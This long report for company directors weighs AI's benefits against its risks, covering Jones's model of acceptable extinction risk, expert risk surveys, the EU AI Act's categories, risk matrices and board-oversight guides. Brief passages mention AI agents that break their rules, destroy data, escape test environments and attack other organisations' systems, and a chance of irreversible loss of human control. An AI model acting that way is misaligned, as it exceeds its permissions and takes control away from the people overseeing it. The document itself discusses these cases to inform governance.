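In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) then considers how much society should pay to make extinction less likely, assuming that someone will build advanced AI. He starts from Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3% and led Americans to cut back their economic activity at a cost of nearly 4% of GDP. If AI is at least as dangerous, Jones argues, a similar effort could be worthwhile.

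Jones acknowledges that the comparison is only suggestive, and nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount. Lashkari adds that Covid deaths and the cost of avoiding them were both well defined, while the danger from AI is speculative and it is less clear what the money would buy. Lashkari also suggests a comparison with climate change, on which the United States spends roughly 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP.

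Jones's main argument uses the value of a statistical life, which regulators use to decide, for example, whether a safer road junction is worth building. It is estimated from what people pay to slightly reduce their chance of dying, or the extra wages they demand to accept a slightly higher one. At $10 million per life, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). The calculation does not count future generations. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley similarly conclude that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes.

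The amount people would pay to remove a risk is worth spending only if the money would actually remove it. In Jones's baseline, the risk is 1% over ten years, spending can eliminate at most half of it, and spending a full year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which would leave a risk of 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives results from 5.9% of GDP, if spending can eliminate at most a fifth of the risk, to 29.5%, if society also gives some weight to future generations.

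Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn assumptions, including a starting risk anywhere from zero to 2%. Optimal spending on reducing the risk averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, either because the risk was tiny or because spending barely reduced it. With starting risks of up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

These percentages are hard to reconcile with Jones's own value of life. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs each person about $134,000 and lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The mismatch seems to come from the length of the model's single period, which appears to count the safety bought over ten years against only one year's cost. If both were counted over the same period, the baseline assumptions would not justify the spending, because spending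 a year's GDP would cost each person $85,000 and buy a risk reduction worth $25,000. A starting risk of 5% would justify it, since the same money would then buy a reduction worth $125,000.

Jones's broader claim, that society spends too little on safety, does not depend on the model. At $10 million each, the lives of about 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. A safety programme that costs $1 billion pays for itself if it lowers the chance of AI killing them all by one in 3.4 million. A programme costing $100 billion, roughly a third of 1% of GDP, has to lower it by one in 34,000. The first few billion dollars could easily reduce the risk enough to justify the spending, although nobody could measure such a small change directly.

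Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, agreed that society should invest significantly but noted that Jones does not specify who would pay. Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, reported that Jones suggested taxing GPUs, the chips that run AI, to fund safety research.

### Where the risk number comes from

All of these results depend on an estimate of how likely a disaster is. Jones uses a baseline of 1% and defends it as conservative by citing a survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. That dependence on wording is one reason to doubt the estimates. Lashkari lists others, including people's tendency to overweight outcomes that are easy to imagine, and quotes critics who think the survey asked its questions from the point of view of people already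 worried about extinction.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used a more careful method, a Delphi study, in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In a Delphi study, experts answer alone and anonymously, then see how the others answered and why, and may revise their answers. This is meant to let them learn from one another without deferring to whoever is most senior or most confident. The study ran three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of its 272 experts, who came from 37 countries, completed all three.

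The experts considered 24 kinds of risk, such as fraud, job losses, cyberattacks and AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk received between 34 and 163 ratings. To rate a risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030.

The experts gave estimates for two futures. If companies and governments carried on as they were, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. The highest averages were 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. If companies and governments took practical, cost-effective precautions, those two averages fell to about 12%, but all 24 risks still had at least a 5% chance of catastrophe.

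Jones's cut-offs, including the 4.9%, apply only to the death of everyone, while the 21.5% also covers lesser catastrophes. Saeri and colleagues define a catastrophe as, for example, more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or rights. A cyberattack that cost more than $100 billion and killed nobody would count. A director therefore can't conclude that society should stop building AI just because 21.5% is higher than 4.9%.

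The difference in definition greatly changes the estimates. Saeri and colleagues report that estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35% in forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths. Forecasters in one tournament put the chance that AI causes human extinction this century at roughly 3%. That is above Jones's cut-off for 10% growth with a curvature of 3 but below the one for a curvature of 2, so even a board that accepted the forecast would not know whether the model justified the risk.

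Saeri and colleagues' panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, who may be more worried than other experts and who, unlike professional forecasters, have no record of accurate predictions. Some volunteered, and only 20% of those invited directly or through colleagues completed the survey. About 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America. The experts disagreed most about the probability of the worst outcomes, which a board would most want to know. The 24 percentages can't be added together because one disaster could fall under several headings.

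The study is better evidence for comparing risks than for their absolute levels. Its experts think weapons and dangerous capabilities deserve more attention than most other risks, and that precautions could cut the chance of catastrophe from them by nearly half. For extinction, directors have only a range of opinions. Lashkari raises the possibility that a decision-maker should then act on the worst credible estimate instead of the average. If credible estimates ran from 0.1% to 10% with an average of 3%, a planner with a curvature of 2 would accept the risk in return for 10% growth when using the average, but not when using the worst estimate.

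### Why a company's answer differs from society's

So far, the planner has counted everyone's gains and losses, but a company's accounts include only its own. Suppose a project will earn a company $10 billion if it goes well. If it goes badly, the company fails and its shareholders lose their $50 billion stake, while society loses $1 trillion, including the shareholders' $50 billion. For now, assume that the company's $10 billion is society's entire gain.

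The company breaks even when (1 − d) × 10 = d × 50, which gives d = 10/60, or about 17%. Society breaks even when (1 − d) × 10 = d × 1,000, which gives d = 10/1,010, or about 1%. For any risk between about 1% and 17%, the project is good for shareholders but bad for society as a whole.

| Chance of disaster | Average result for the company | Average result for society |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | +$9.7 billion | +$4.95 billion |
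| 5% | +$7 billion | −$40.5 billion |
| 20% | −$2 billion | −$192 billion |

Customers also gain from a successful project. If they got another $50 billion of value beyond what they paid, society's break-even risk would rise to about 5.7%, which would narrow the gap but not close it. Managers who want a board to count the benefits to customers should also count the harm to outsiders.

Lawsuits cannot fully correct the problem, because a company can pay out no more than it has. The victims absorb the rest, according to an analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. If a court ordered the company to pay $1 trillion, the shareholders would still lose only $50 billion. Charging the company in advance works better. With a 5% chance of disaster, the expected harm to everyone else is 5% of $950 billion, or $47.5 billion. A company that had to pay that much before it started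 would drop the project. A tax on GPUs would be a cruder version of this charge, because it would be based on computing power rather than danger.

Competition makes restraint harder. Jones told Gilson that AI developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. A developer reasons that the others will not stop if it slows down, and that it may be safer than they are. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. In the model, having more firms in the race increases the share of the industry's resources that goes to speed, and the danger rises. Above a certain market size, firms keep racing even though they expect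 reaching AGI to lose them money on average.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, limits on resources and binding commitments to go slower can sometimes help. The result is theoretical, and nobody has measured whether the real industry is above that market size. But it does imply that a board cannot take its rivals' spending as proof that the race is worth winning.

### Waiting for a safer system

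Jones's cut-offs are based on a fixed risk, but a planner could also wait until AI is safer. In the one-shot version with a curvature of 2, even a small reduction in risk can justify a delay. At a risk of 10%, accepting AI gives an average utility of 0.9 × 6.9 = 6.21 a year, compared with 6 without it, so waiting a year loses 0.21. Each percentage point off the risk adds 0.069 in every later year, or about 3.45 in total if people discount the future by 2% a year. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if a year of safety research lowers the risk from 10% to 9.94% or less. At a risk of 1%, the same year has to lower it to about 0.76% or less, because accepting AI then brings a larger gain and postponing it loses more.

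Even when the risk is below the cut-off, society may do better to wait. A 10% risk passes the one-shot test, for example, but almost any useful safety research would make waiting the better choice. A company may still refuse to wait because a rival could take the market in the meantime, a loss the planner doesn't face.

The argument fails if the extra time does not improve safety. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a developer that a rival might overtake if it falls more than 12 months behind its fastest schedule. The numbers come from the pessimistic judgements of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. At full speed, the chance of an irreversible loss of human control is 75%. If the developer first puts all its computing power into safety research and then resumes development, the chance falls to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of AI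 services over five years. But if safety research is less than about 57% as productive as the group's judgements imply, no schedule can keep the monthly risk below the limit without a delay of more than 12 months. Gan notes that nobody has measured that productivity. Managers who propose a pause should therefore say what research they will do during it and what result would show that the risk has fallen.

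The economists Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, whose work Jones cites, have argued for going faster. They suggest that humanity may be living through a temporary period of danger, in which it is powerful enough to destroy itself but not rich enough to spend much on safety. Faster growth could shorten that period. The argument depends on a whole society turning its wealth into protection, so a company cannot use it to justify speeding up its own release without adding any protection.

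### Future generations and repeated gambles

Extinction would prevent the lives of people not yet born, but in Jones's model, giving those people more weight lowers the acceptable risk only if AI leaves life expectancy unchanged. With a curvature of 2 and unlimited consumption, putting much more weight on the future lowers the cut-off from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves death rates, the same change raises the cut-off from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would also live longer.

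A result that allows a 91% chance of extinction is more a reason to doubt the method than to take the gamble. The planner adds up everyone's utility, so longer lives count partly because they make the population larger. harsimony tried several ways of valuing population growth, and the acceptable risk ranged from 8% to 52%. Data about AI cannot settle which of them a board should use, because that is a moral choice.

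harsimony also points out that a rule suited to a single gamble can be ruinous if people apply it again and again. A planner who accepts a 4.9% risk once has a 95.1% chance of surviving. A planner who accepts ten such risks in a row has only about a 60% chance. AI developers release several models a year, so a board that judges each release separately could approve every one of them and still accept a total risk that it would have refused at the start. It can avoid this by setting a limit for the whole programme and subtracting from it with each release.

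### A planner's model in a boardroom

Jones warns that his results are neither predictions nor prescriptions, according to *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from SIEPR, the Stanford institute where he is a senior fellow. An executive could still misuse them by claiming that economists have shown that a 5% risk of extinction is acceptable.

The 4.9% limit applies to AI that makes everyone's consumption grow by 10% a year, and no single project does that. If a project's whole benefit to society is $10 billion, the highest acceptable risk of extinction is about one in 340,000, even counting only American lives at $10 million each. An executive who applies the 4.9% limit to one project is crediting it with the benefits of the entire AI boom. If rivals would have produced most of the growth anyway, the board should count only the benefit that the project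 adds and weigh it against the danger that the project adds.

Jones also assumes that everyone shares the growth equally. In the most extreme scenario to 2030 by Korinek and colleagues, nearly all the extra income goes to the owners of capital. People who gained no income would have no reason to accept any risk unless AI also lengthened their lives.

The model treats everyone as one person, but people differ in how much risk they would accept. Jones expects poor people might accept more risk than rich people, because extra income matters more to them. He also told SIEPR that the entrepreneurs who design AI may be more willing to gamble than the average person. An entrepreneur with a curvature close to 1 would accept a 35% chance of extinction in return for 10% growth, while a customer with a curvature of 3, who has no vote on the company's board, would accept at most 1.9%.

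## The EU AI Act: sorting AI projects by how they are used

Jones's planner needs an estimate of how likely a disaster is, and a board rarely has a good one. Under the European Union's AI Act, a company can classify most projects without that estimate, because the category depends mainly on what people will use the system for. Each kind of use brings its own duties. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Article 50*, the law covers any company that puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever that company is based, so a board in Chicago may have to apply it.

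A company's duties depend on its role. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and offers it under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. A bank that buys credit-scoring software is a deployer, but if it puts its own brand on a chatbot that runs on another company's model, it counts as the chatbot's provider. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) makes this point about in-house chatbots generally.

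### The categories and their duties

The Act bans some uses outright. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the law, counts nine banned practices:

- harmful manipulation and deception
- harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities
- social scoring
- predicting that a particular person will commit a crime
- collecting faces from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases
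- reading emotions in workplaces and schools
- using biometric data to deduce certain protected characteristics
- live identification of people in public places by police
- generating sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material

Several of these bans have narrow exceptions.

High-risk systems are legal, but only under strict conditions. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes two ways a system can become high-risk. The first covers products that already need an independent safety assessment under EU law, such as many medical devices, when AI is the product itself or a safety component of it. The second covers listed sensitive uses in eight areas, which the law firm Cuatrecasas gives as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement,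 migration, and justice and democratic processes. A system with a listed use can be exempt if it does only a narrow or preparatory task, but its provider must document the reasoning and register the system.

Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, use training data of adequate quality, keep technical documentation and logs, and design the system so that people can oversee it. They must show that it meets the requirements before sale, and monitor how it performs after sale. Deployers must follow the instructions and assign competent people to oversee the system.

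For chatbots and systems that generate images, sound or text, the Act mainly requires transparency. Users must know that they are dealing with a machine, and generated content must carry a marker that software can detect. All remaining systems, including spam filters and AI in video games, face no special requirements.

General-purpose models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, have separate rules because nobody can list all their uses in advance. The law regulates these models according to their capabilities, whereas it regulates AI systems according to their risks (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025). Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

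Providers of the most advanced models have further duties if those models pose "systemic risk". The European Commission defines this as a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models of the day, or from others with an equivalent impact. One example is making chemical or biological weapons easier to develop. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. A provider can contest this by showing that the model's capabilities do not present such a risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge (2025). Otherwise it must test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

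These are the only rules in the Act that deal directly with catastrophe, and they involve company boards. The voluntary code has roles for overseeing, owning and monitoring risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes a fourth, assurance, which means checking that the other three work. It also says that the people in all four roles need enough staff, money, information and computing power, and that the company's management bodies must oversee this.

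### The dates after the 2026 changes

The high-risk rules for listed uses were due to start in August 2026. In July the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

| Rules | Date they begin to apply |
|---|---|
| The first eight bans | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 (fines from 2 August 2026) |
| Disclosure duties for chatbots and generated content | 2 August 2026 |
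| The ban on AI that makes non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk rules for listed uses, such as recruitment and credit | 2 December 2027 (originally August 2026) |
| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 (originally August 2027) |

The EU delayed the rules because European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that show companies how to comply, and many countries had not set up their regulators. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and that the law still demands too much of high-risk systems. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on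 another delay, because the new dates are fixed whether or not the standards are ready.

The postponement gives managers a reason to hurry. A high-risk system that is on the market before its compliance date falls under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. If one company starts selling recruitment software in November 2027 and another starts selling the same software in January 2028, the second must meet every high-risk requirement immediately, while the first can wait until it significantly redesigns the product. This also gives the first company a reason to keep an old design, even if a new one would make fewer mistakes. A director who hears that a launch must happen before December 2027 should ask whether the product is ready.

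Fines for a banned practice can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For breaking the disclosure or high-risk rules, the limit is €15 million or 3%, again whichever is higher. A company with turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €140 million in the first case and €60 million in the second. For smaller companies, the limit is the fixed amount or the percentage, whichever is lower.

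### Sorting five projects

A manager can place a project by answering these questions in order. More than one set of duties can apply to the same system.

1. Is the use on the list of bans?
2. Is it one of the listed high-risk uses, or does the AI form part of a product that needs an independent safety assessment?
3. If it is a listed use, does the system do only a narrow or preparatory task?
4. Does the system talk to people or generate content?
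5. Is the company supplying a general-purpose model, and is that model powerful enough to pose systemic risk?

A furniture retailer wants a customer-service chatbot to answer questions about deliveries. The use is neither banned nor listed, and no product-safety law covers it. Because the chatbot talks to people, the retailer must tell them that they are dealing with an AI system. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency* suggests a notice at the start of the conversation. The retailer needs no notice if the software only drafts replies for an employee who sends the final answer. If the retailer adds mood detection to its telephone line, it must tell callers about that too.

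**CV screening.** An employer wants software that compares applications with a job description and produces a shortlist. Recruitment is on the high-risk list. The European Commission considers a nearly identical product in a worked example and concludes that the exemptions do not apply, because the software materially influences who gets considered. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, explains that the system can be high-risk even if a human makes the final decision, a defence managers often raise. Human oversight is one of the duties for high-risk systems, so it does not exempt them. If the employer later used the software to read its staff's emotions in video meetings, it would break a ban already in force.

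**Credit scoring.** Using a model to decide which people can borrow from a bank is also a listed use, because a refusal can shut someone out of an essential service. The bank could use AI to assess loans to large companies, or to detect fraud, without entering the category. Before using the scoring system, the bank must assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights. Under the 2026 changes, it can refer to its existing data-protection assessment instead of repeating the work.

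Software that looks for tumours in scans is a medical device. If medical device law requires an outside body to assess it, it is high-risk under the AI Act's product route, and its manufacturer can have the requirements of both laws checked in one procedure. A hospital's appointment software would normally not be high-risk, because the 2026 law excludes AI used only for convenience or efficiency, unless its failure would endanger health.

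A developer that sells access to a large language model has to meet the rules for general-purpose models, plus the systemic-risk duties if training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. If it also sells a ready-made assistant, the assistant has to be classified separately. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, an assistant marketed for almost any purpose counts as high-risk unless the developer consistently excludes high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows a recruiter using the product. DLA Piper (2026) says this "may set a high bar". The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

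| Project | Category | Fact that decides it | Main duties apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-service chatbot | Disclosure | It talks to the public | August 2026 |
| CV screening | High-risk, listed use | It influences who gets a job | December 2027 |
| Credit scoring | High-risk, listed use | It influences who gets a loan | December 2027 |
| Diagnostic device | High-risk, product | It needs an outside safety assessment | August 2028 |
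| General-purpose model | Separate rules | Its capabilities, presumed from training calculations | August 2025 |

### Voluntary tools: NIST and ISO/IEC 42001

The Act sets out what a company must do, but it doesn't determine whether a project is a good idea. To judge that, many companies use voluntary tools such as the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency. The framework organises risk management into four functions, which the audit firm I.S. Partners summarises as govern, map, measure and manage.

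For the CV software, governing would mean naming the executive who answers for it. Mapping would mean finding out whom it affects, including applicants who never learn that software rejected them. Measuring would mean checking how often it rejects qualified people, and whether it does so more often for women or older applicants. Managing would mean deciding how to respond to the results, such as by fixing the software, limiting it or dropping it. The framework has no bans or categories, so two companies could follow it faithfully and make opposite decisions about the same product.

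NIST is revising the framework. In a July 2025 plan, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. A company that relies on the framework to identify harms such as misinformation should write them into its own policy. In April 2026, NIST announced work on a profile for critical infrastructure, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page.

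ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, covering matters such as policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits. An outside auditor can certify that a company meets it, which is why *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*, an online reference page, calls it "the certifiable complement" to the NIST framework. The certificate covers how a company works, so a certified company can still build a bad product. Nor does it prove compliance with the AI Act, because the Act's presumption of compliance applies only to companies that follow its own harmonised European standards.

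### How a risk matrix can mislead

The risk matrix is probably the tool directors see most often. Managers score each risk from one to five for both likelihood and severity, multiply the two scores, and colour the result green, amber or red. The first section showed that a scale that stops at five gives bankruptcy and extinction the same severity, and multiplying the scores causes further problems.

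Suppose a company gives its top severity score to any loss above $100 million and its lowest likelihood score to any chance below 1% a year. It compares three risks from an AI system.

| Risk | Likelihood × severity | Chance in a year | Loss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent small fault | 5 × 2 = 10 | 90% | $1 million | $0.9 million |
| Rare lawsuit | 1 × 5 = 5 | 0.5% | $180 million | $0.9 million |
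| Rare disaster | 1 × 5 = 5 | 0.5% | $10 billion | $50 million |

The matrix ranks the small fault first, with twice the disaster's score, although the disaster's expected loss is about 56 times as large. It also gives the lawsuit and the disaster the same score. The directors might doubt the 0.5% estimate for the disaster, but its expected loss is larger than the small fault's as long as its chance is above about one in 11,000.

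The scores mislead because they are only ranks. A severity of five is worse than a two, but not necessarily two and a half times worse, and here the loss is 10,000 times as large. Wolters Kluwer compares this with temperature, where 70 degrees is not twice as hot as 35. A company can partly fix the problem by making each step on both scales ten times the last, extending the severity scale to cover the largest losses, and adding the scores instead of multiplying them. Suppose a chance of 10% or more scores 5, 1% to 10% scores 4 and 0.1% to 1% scores 3, while a $1 million loss scores 2 and a $10 billion loss scores 6. The fault then scores 5 + 2 = 7 and the disaster scores 3 + 6 = 9.

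The risk analyst Tony Cox, the best-known critic of the matrix, examined its mathematics in 2008. Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, lists Cox's main findings. A typical matrix can correctly compare only a small fraction of pairs of risks. It can give the same rating to risks of very different size, as with the lawsuit and the disaster, and can even rate a smaller risk above a larger one. Cox added that the categories are a poor guide to spending on protection, and that people can reasonably disagree about which category an uncertain loss belongs in.

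Cox showed that a risk matrix can do worse than chance when severe risks tend to be unlikely and likely ones tend to be mild. The blog Eight to Late (2009) works through the proof. For example, a simple matrix might count a probability above 50% or a loss above $50 million as high, and rate a risk "medium" if one of the two is high and "low" if neither is. A billing error with a 70% chance of costing $5 million would get "medium", and so would a data breach with a 5% chance of costing $70 million. Each has an expected loss of $3.5 million. A failed software upgrade with a 40% chance of costing $35 million would get "low", yet its expected loss is $14 million. A manager who followed these ratings would fix the upgrade last, whereas tossing a coin to choose between it and either of the other risks would be right half the time. AI projects often fit this pattern, because everyday errors cause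 small losses and disasters are rare.

Petroleum engineers reached a similar view of their own industry. A review in JPT, a petroleum engineering journal, looked at 30 papers that promoted risk matrices as best practice and found that some of the flaws can be corrected while others are harder to fix. One known flaw is centring bias, people's habit of avoiding the ends of a scale. For example, a manager who does not want to look alarmist may give a possible catastrophe a middle score.

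Talbot accepts Cox's list but says matrices can be very effective for getting timely results in a workshop and for presenting data. Even the critical *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) acknowledges that people like them because they are simple and work with little or no data. These are fair reasons to use a matrix for triage. If managers have 40 proposals and one afternoon, a rough sort will show which ones need a closer look. But they don't justify treating the scores as a ranking or relying on a matrix for rare disasters. A sensible rule is to take every risk with the top severity score out of the matrix, whatever its likelihood, and have someone estimate its probability and harm separately.

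### What sorting by use does well and what it leaves out

Directors without technical training can check a classification under the Act, because it mostly depends on plain facts about whom the system is for and what it helps to decide. They don't need to estimate probabilities, and they can't use profit to justify a banned practice, as they could with an expected-value calculation. The Act also makes some external harm visible early. An employer's accounts leave out the harm to rejected job applicants, but they include the cost of testing for unfair rejections and the risk of a fine.

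The weakness of this system is that providers classify their own products. Regulators can challenge the classification, but usually only afterward. Managers who want to avoid the high-risk duties have a reason to describe the product narrowly, while the sales team has a reason to describe it broadly. A director can catch the mismatch by comparing the classification memo with the sales brochure.

Projects in the same category can also differ widely in how much harm they could do. Software that marks school exams and software that keeps a power grid safe are both high-risk. The £200,000 chatbot from the first section, which talks to teenagers about their health, could end up in the same category as the furniture retailer's chatbot if its maker presented it as general conversation and not as a medical device. The Act would ban it if it manipulated teenagers or exploited their age in a harmful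 way. Otherwise, the main duty would be to tell them that it is a machine. That would not address the complaints of the families who sued Character.AI, which were not about children mistaking a chatbot for a person.

The classification also leaves out how much good a project would do. The diagnostic device and the CV software are both high-risk, though the device might find thousands of cancers early and the software saves a personnel department some reading. The Commission must consider benefits when it adds a use to the list, but a company gets no lighter treatment because its own project would do more good. This omission matters less because the high-risk category sets conditions and does not forbid anything, so the company can decide whether the benefit justifies the cost of meeting them. A board that stops at the classification has therefore skipped the first of the five questions, about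 how large the benefit is and who receives it.

Capabilities that appear after release cause a deeper problem because a system's category depends on its intended purpose, which the provider sets before selling it. By definition, that purpose excludes misuse, even if it is foreseeable. If an office assistant turns out to give useful advice on making a pathogen, its use category stays the same. Only the systemic-risk rules would apply, and they rely first on the number of calculations used in training, which measures effort rather than danger. Some American state laws on frontier developers focus on the model's developer instead of its uses, and the largest AI companies organise their own safety frameworks around tested capabilities.

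The Commission reviews the list of high-risk uses every year and can add to it, but only for harms that someone has already noticed. The newest ban, on "nudification" apps, came after the apps had already spread and took effect only this month. It also departs from sorting by use. Providers may not sell an image generator that was never meant for such pictures if it can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them and lacks reasonable safeguards. This rule depends on what a system can do and how well its maker controls it, which is closer to what a board would want to know about a dangerous model.

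AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own over many steps, fit the categories worst. One agent might both answer customers and rank job applicants. The draft guidelines try to deal with this by treating linked components as one system, so a company cannot split a recruitment tool into small modules and claim that each does only a preparatory task. According to Enzai, which sells AI compliance software, the same rule covers agents that work together towards a high-risk purpose. The law firm Arthur Cox says a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it, because its classification depends on its intended purpose.

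That approach works less well when nobody intended the high-risk use, for example when an office manager asks a general agent to pick the ten best applicants. Under the Act, a company that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk can take on all the duties of a provider, and here that could happen without any executive deciding it. The Commission is still writing guidance on when that rule applies. Meanwhile, a company can limit which files and programs each agent may open, and have someone check the agents' logs for tasks that nobody approved.

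## The NACD guide: the questions directors are told to ask

A board can limit an AI system only if it knows the system exists, and directors often have to ask to find out. The National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD) in the United States publishes guides on what to ask. Its *AI and Board Governance* (2023) introduced directors to the technology and its risks when only 28% of them said boards regularly discussed AI. NACD's more practical *Implementing AI Governance* (Sandlin, Ludwig and van Giffen, September 2025) divides a board's work on AI into strategy, spending, risk and technical competence.

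### What the guide asks of a board

On strategy, directors should first agree on why AI matters to the business, then review the company's AI pilots, the small trials that come before a full launch. Managers should set a threshold for success before each pilot starts. Sandlin and colleagues suggest that 15% to 25% of pilots might realistically go into full use, and they treat executives' reluctance to end failing pilots as a warning sign.

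The NACD guide recommends that boards approve AI spending as part of the annual budget, because many small pilots can add up to a large commitment that no single request reveals. It also recommends that boards protect promising pilots from premature cuts, which is safe only if the thresholds for success are already in place.

The guide gives less help with risk appetite. Sandlin and colleagues advise managers to add AI to the company's existing risk reviews and to rank projects partly by how much risk the company tolerates, but they don't explain how directors should decide what is tolerable. They also advise measuring AI risk "in economic terms", which suits a cost overrun better than an injury to a customer.

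Each board committee has a charter, a document that lists its duties, and the guide divides parts of AI oversight among the three usual committees. The compensation committee considers the effects on pay and staff. The audit committee checks data protection, legal compliance and whether the company exaggerates what its AI can do. The nominating committee is responsible for directors' skills. Writing these duties into the charters should prevent any risk from being left without a responsible committee.

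Quarterly reporting may be too slow, so the guide suggests monthly or even fortnightly updates. It also warns against "circular governance", in which the executives whom the board oversees decide the terms of the oversight. One remedy is to bring in outside experts. *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance* (Jørgensen, 2026) suggests that directors could also use AI themselves to analyse information and challenge managers, and that investors and courts may come to expect this.

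Every director should understand the basics of AI, so that the board does not depend on one expert. The nominating committee should check any director's claim to AI experience. One company trained its directors with a simulated lawsuit over discrimination by an AI system, and the exercise revealed gaps in the company's procedures.

### Other lists

EqualAI, an American nonprofit that trains companies in AI governance, published its own list of questions in January 2026 with help from the law firm WilmerHale. The *AI Governance Playbook for Boards* (2026) starts with an inventory of every AI system in the company, including those that break company policy. Miriam Vogel, EqualAI's president, said on a WilmerHale podcast that companies often struggle to work out where they use AI. Directors then pick out the high-risk uses, such as decisions about jobs, loans, housing or healthcare. Other questions,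 drawn from American court cases about board oversight, include whether managers withhold key reports and whether the minutes show regular discussion of the main risks.

EqualAI recommends that companies have policies for assessing a system's effects on individuals and society, and for phasing a system out safely. The 2025 NACD guide mostly leaves out both subjects.

*Boards Need to Step Up on AI*, a post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, summarises a working paper by four board advisers and academics. They describe two kinds of bad board. A "clueless" board leaves AI to the technology chief and reads a short, sanitised update each quarter. A "FOMO" board, driven by fear of missing out, approves everything because competitors are moving fast. The paper recommends that boards ask the same four questions every quarter. Where will AI create or destroy value, and when would the company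 stop? Are its defences keeping up with attacks that use AI? Can it carry out its plans? Where is AI risk acceptable, and who is accountable for it?

Each question has a rule for when to raise the alarm. For example, managers must alert the board if spending rises without results, or if anyone uses AI for a purpose that the board has ruled out. These rules make the list more demanding than NACD's. The paper compares AI risk to bank lending, where a good bank prices the risk of each loan and holds reserves instead of refusing to lend. The comparison works for losses that the company bears itself, but it works badly for harm to people outside the company, which a bank's reserves don't cover.

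AI agents make the questions harder to answer, since staff can now build agents themselves and no board can review each one. A&O Shearman's *The Board's Role In Governing AI, Agents And Beyond* (2026) warns that one agent's error can spread through connected systems, that agents sometimes break their rules, and that they can destroy data without any attacker. It cites recent cases of agents escaping their test environments and targeting other organisations' systems. The law firm advises boards to concentrate on the most valuable and most dangerous uses, ask for regular figures on them, and check that controls match the limits the board has set. It also calls moving too slowly one of the biggest risks. The advice is sensible but general, and a board would still have to decide what an agent may do without a person's approval.

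### Telling a good answer from an evasive one

The lists overlap a great deal, and most of their questions ask for one of six kinds of information. The table gives made-up answers for a fictional insurer that wants an AI agent to settle small travel claims.

| What the board wants to find out | Question | Good answer | Evasive answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the company uses AI | Which systems are running, including any that staff set up themselves? | We found 34. Staff had set up nine without approval, and we have closed four of those. | All our AI use follows company policy. |
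| What counts as failure | What result would make you end this project? | We stop if it makes more mistakes than our clerks in the June test. | It's early, but the signs are encouraging. |
| Who could get hurt | Who loses when the agent is wrong? | In the trial it wrongly refused 12 of 1,000 claims, mostly from people with medical problems. A clerk now checks every refusal. | Customers love the faster service. |
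| Who can stop it | Who can switch it off, and what would make them do it? | The head of claims, if wrong refusals pass 2% in any week. We practised in March. | We monitor it continuously. |
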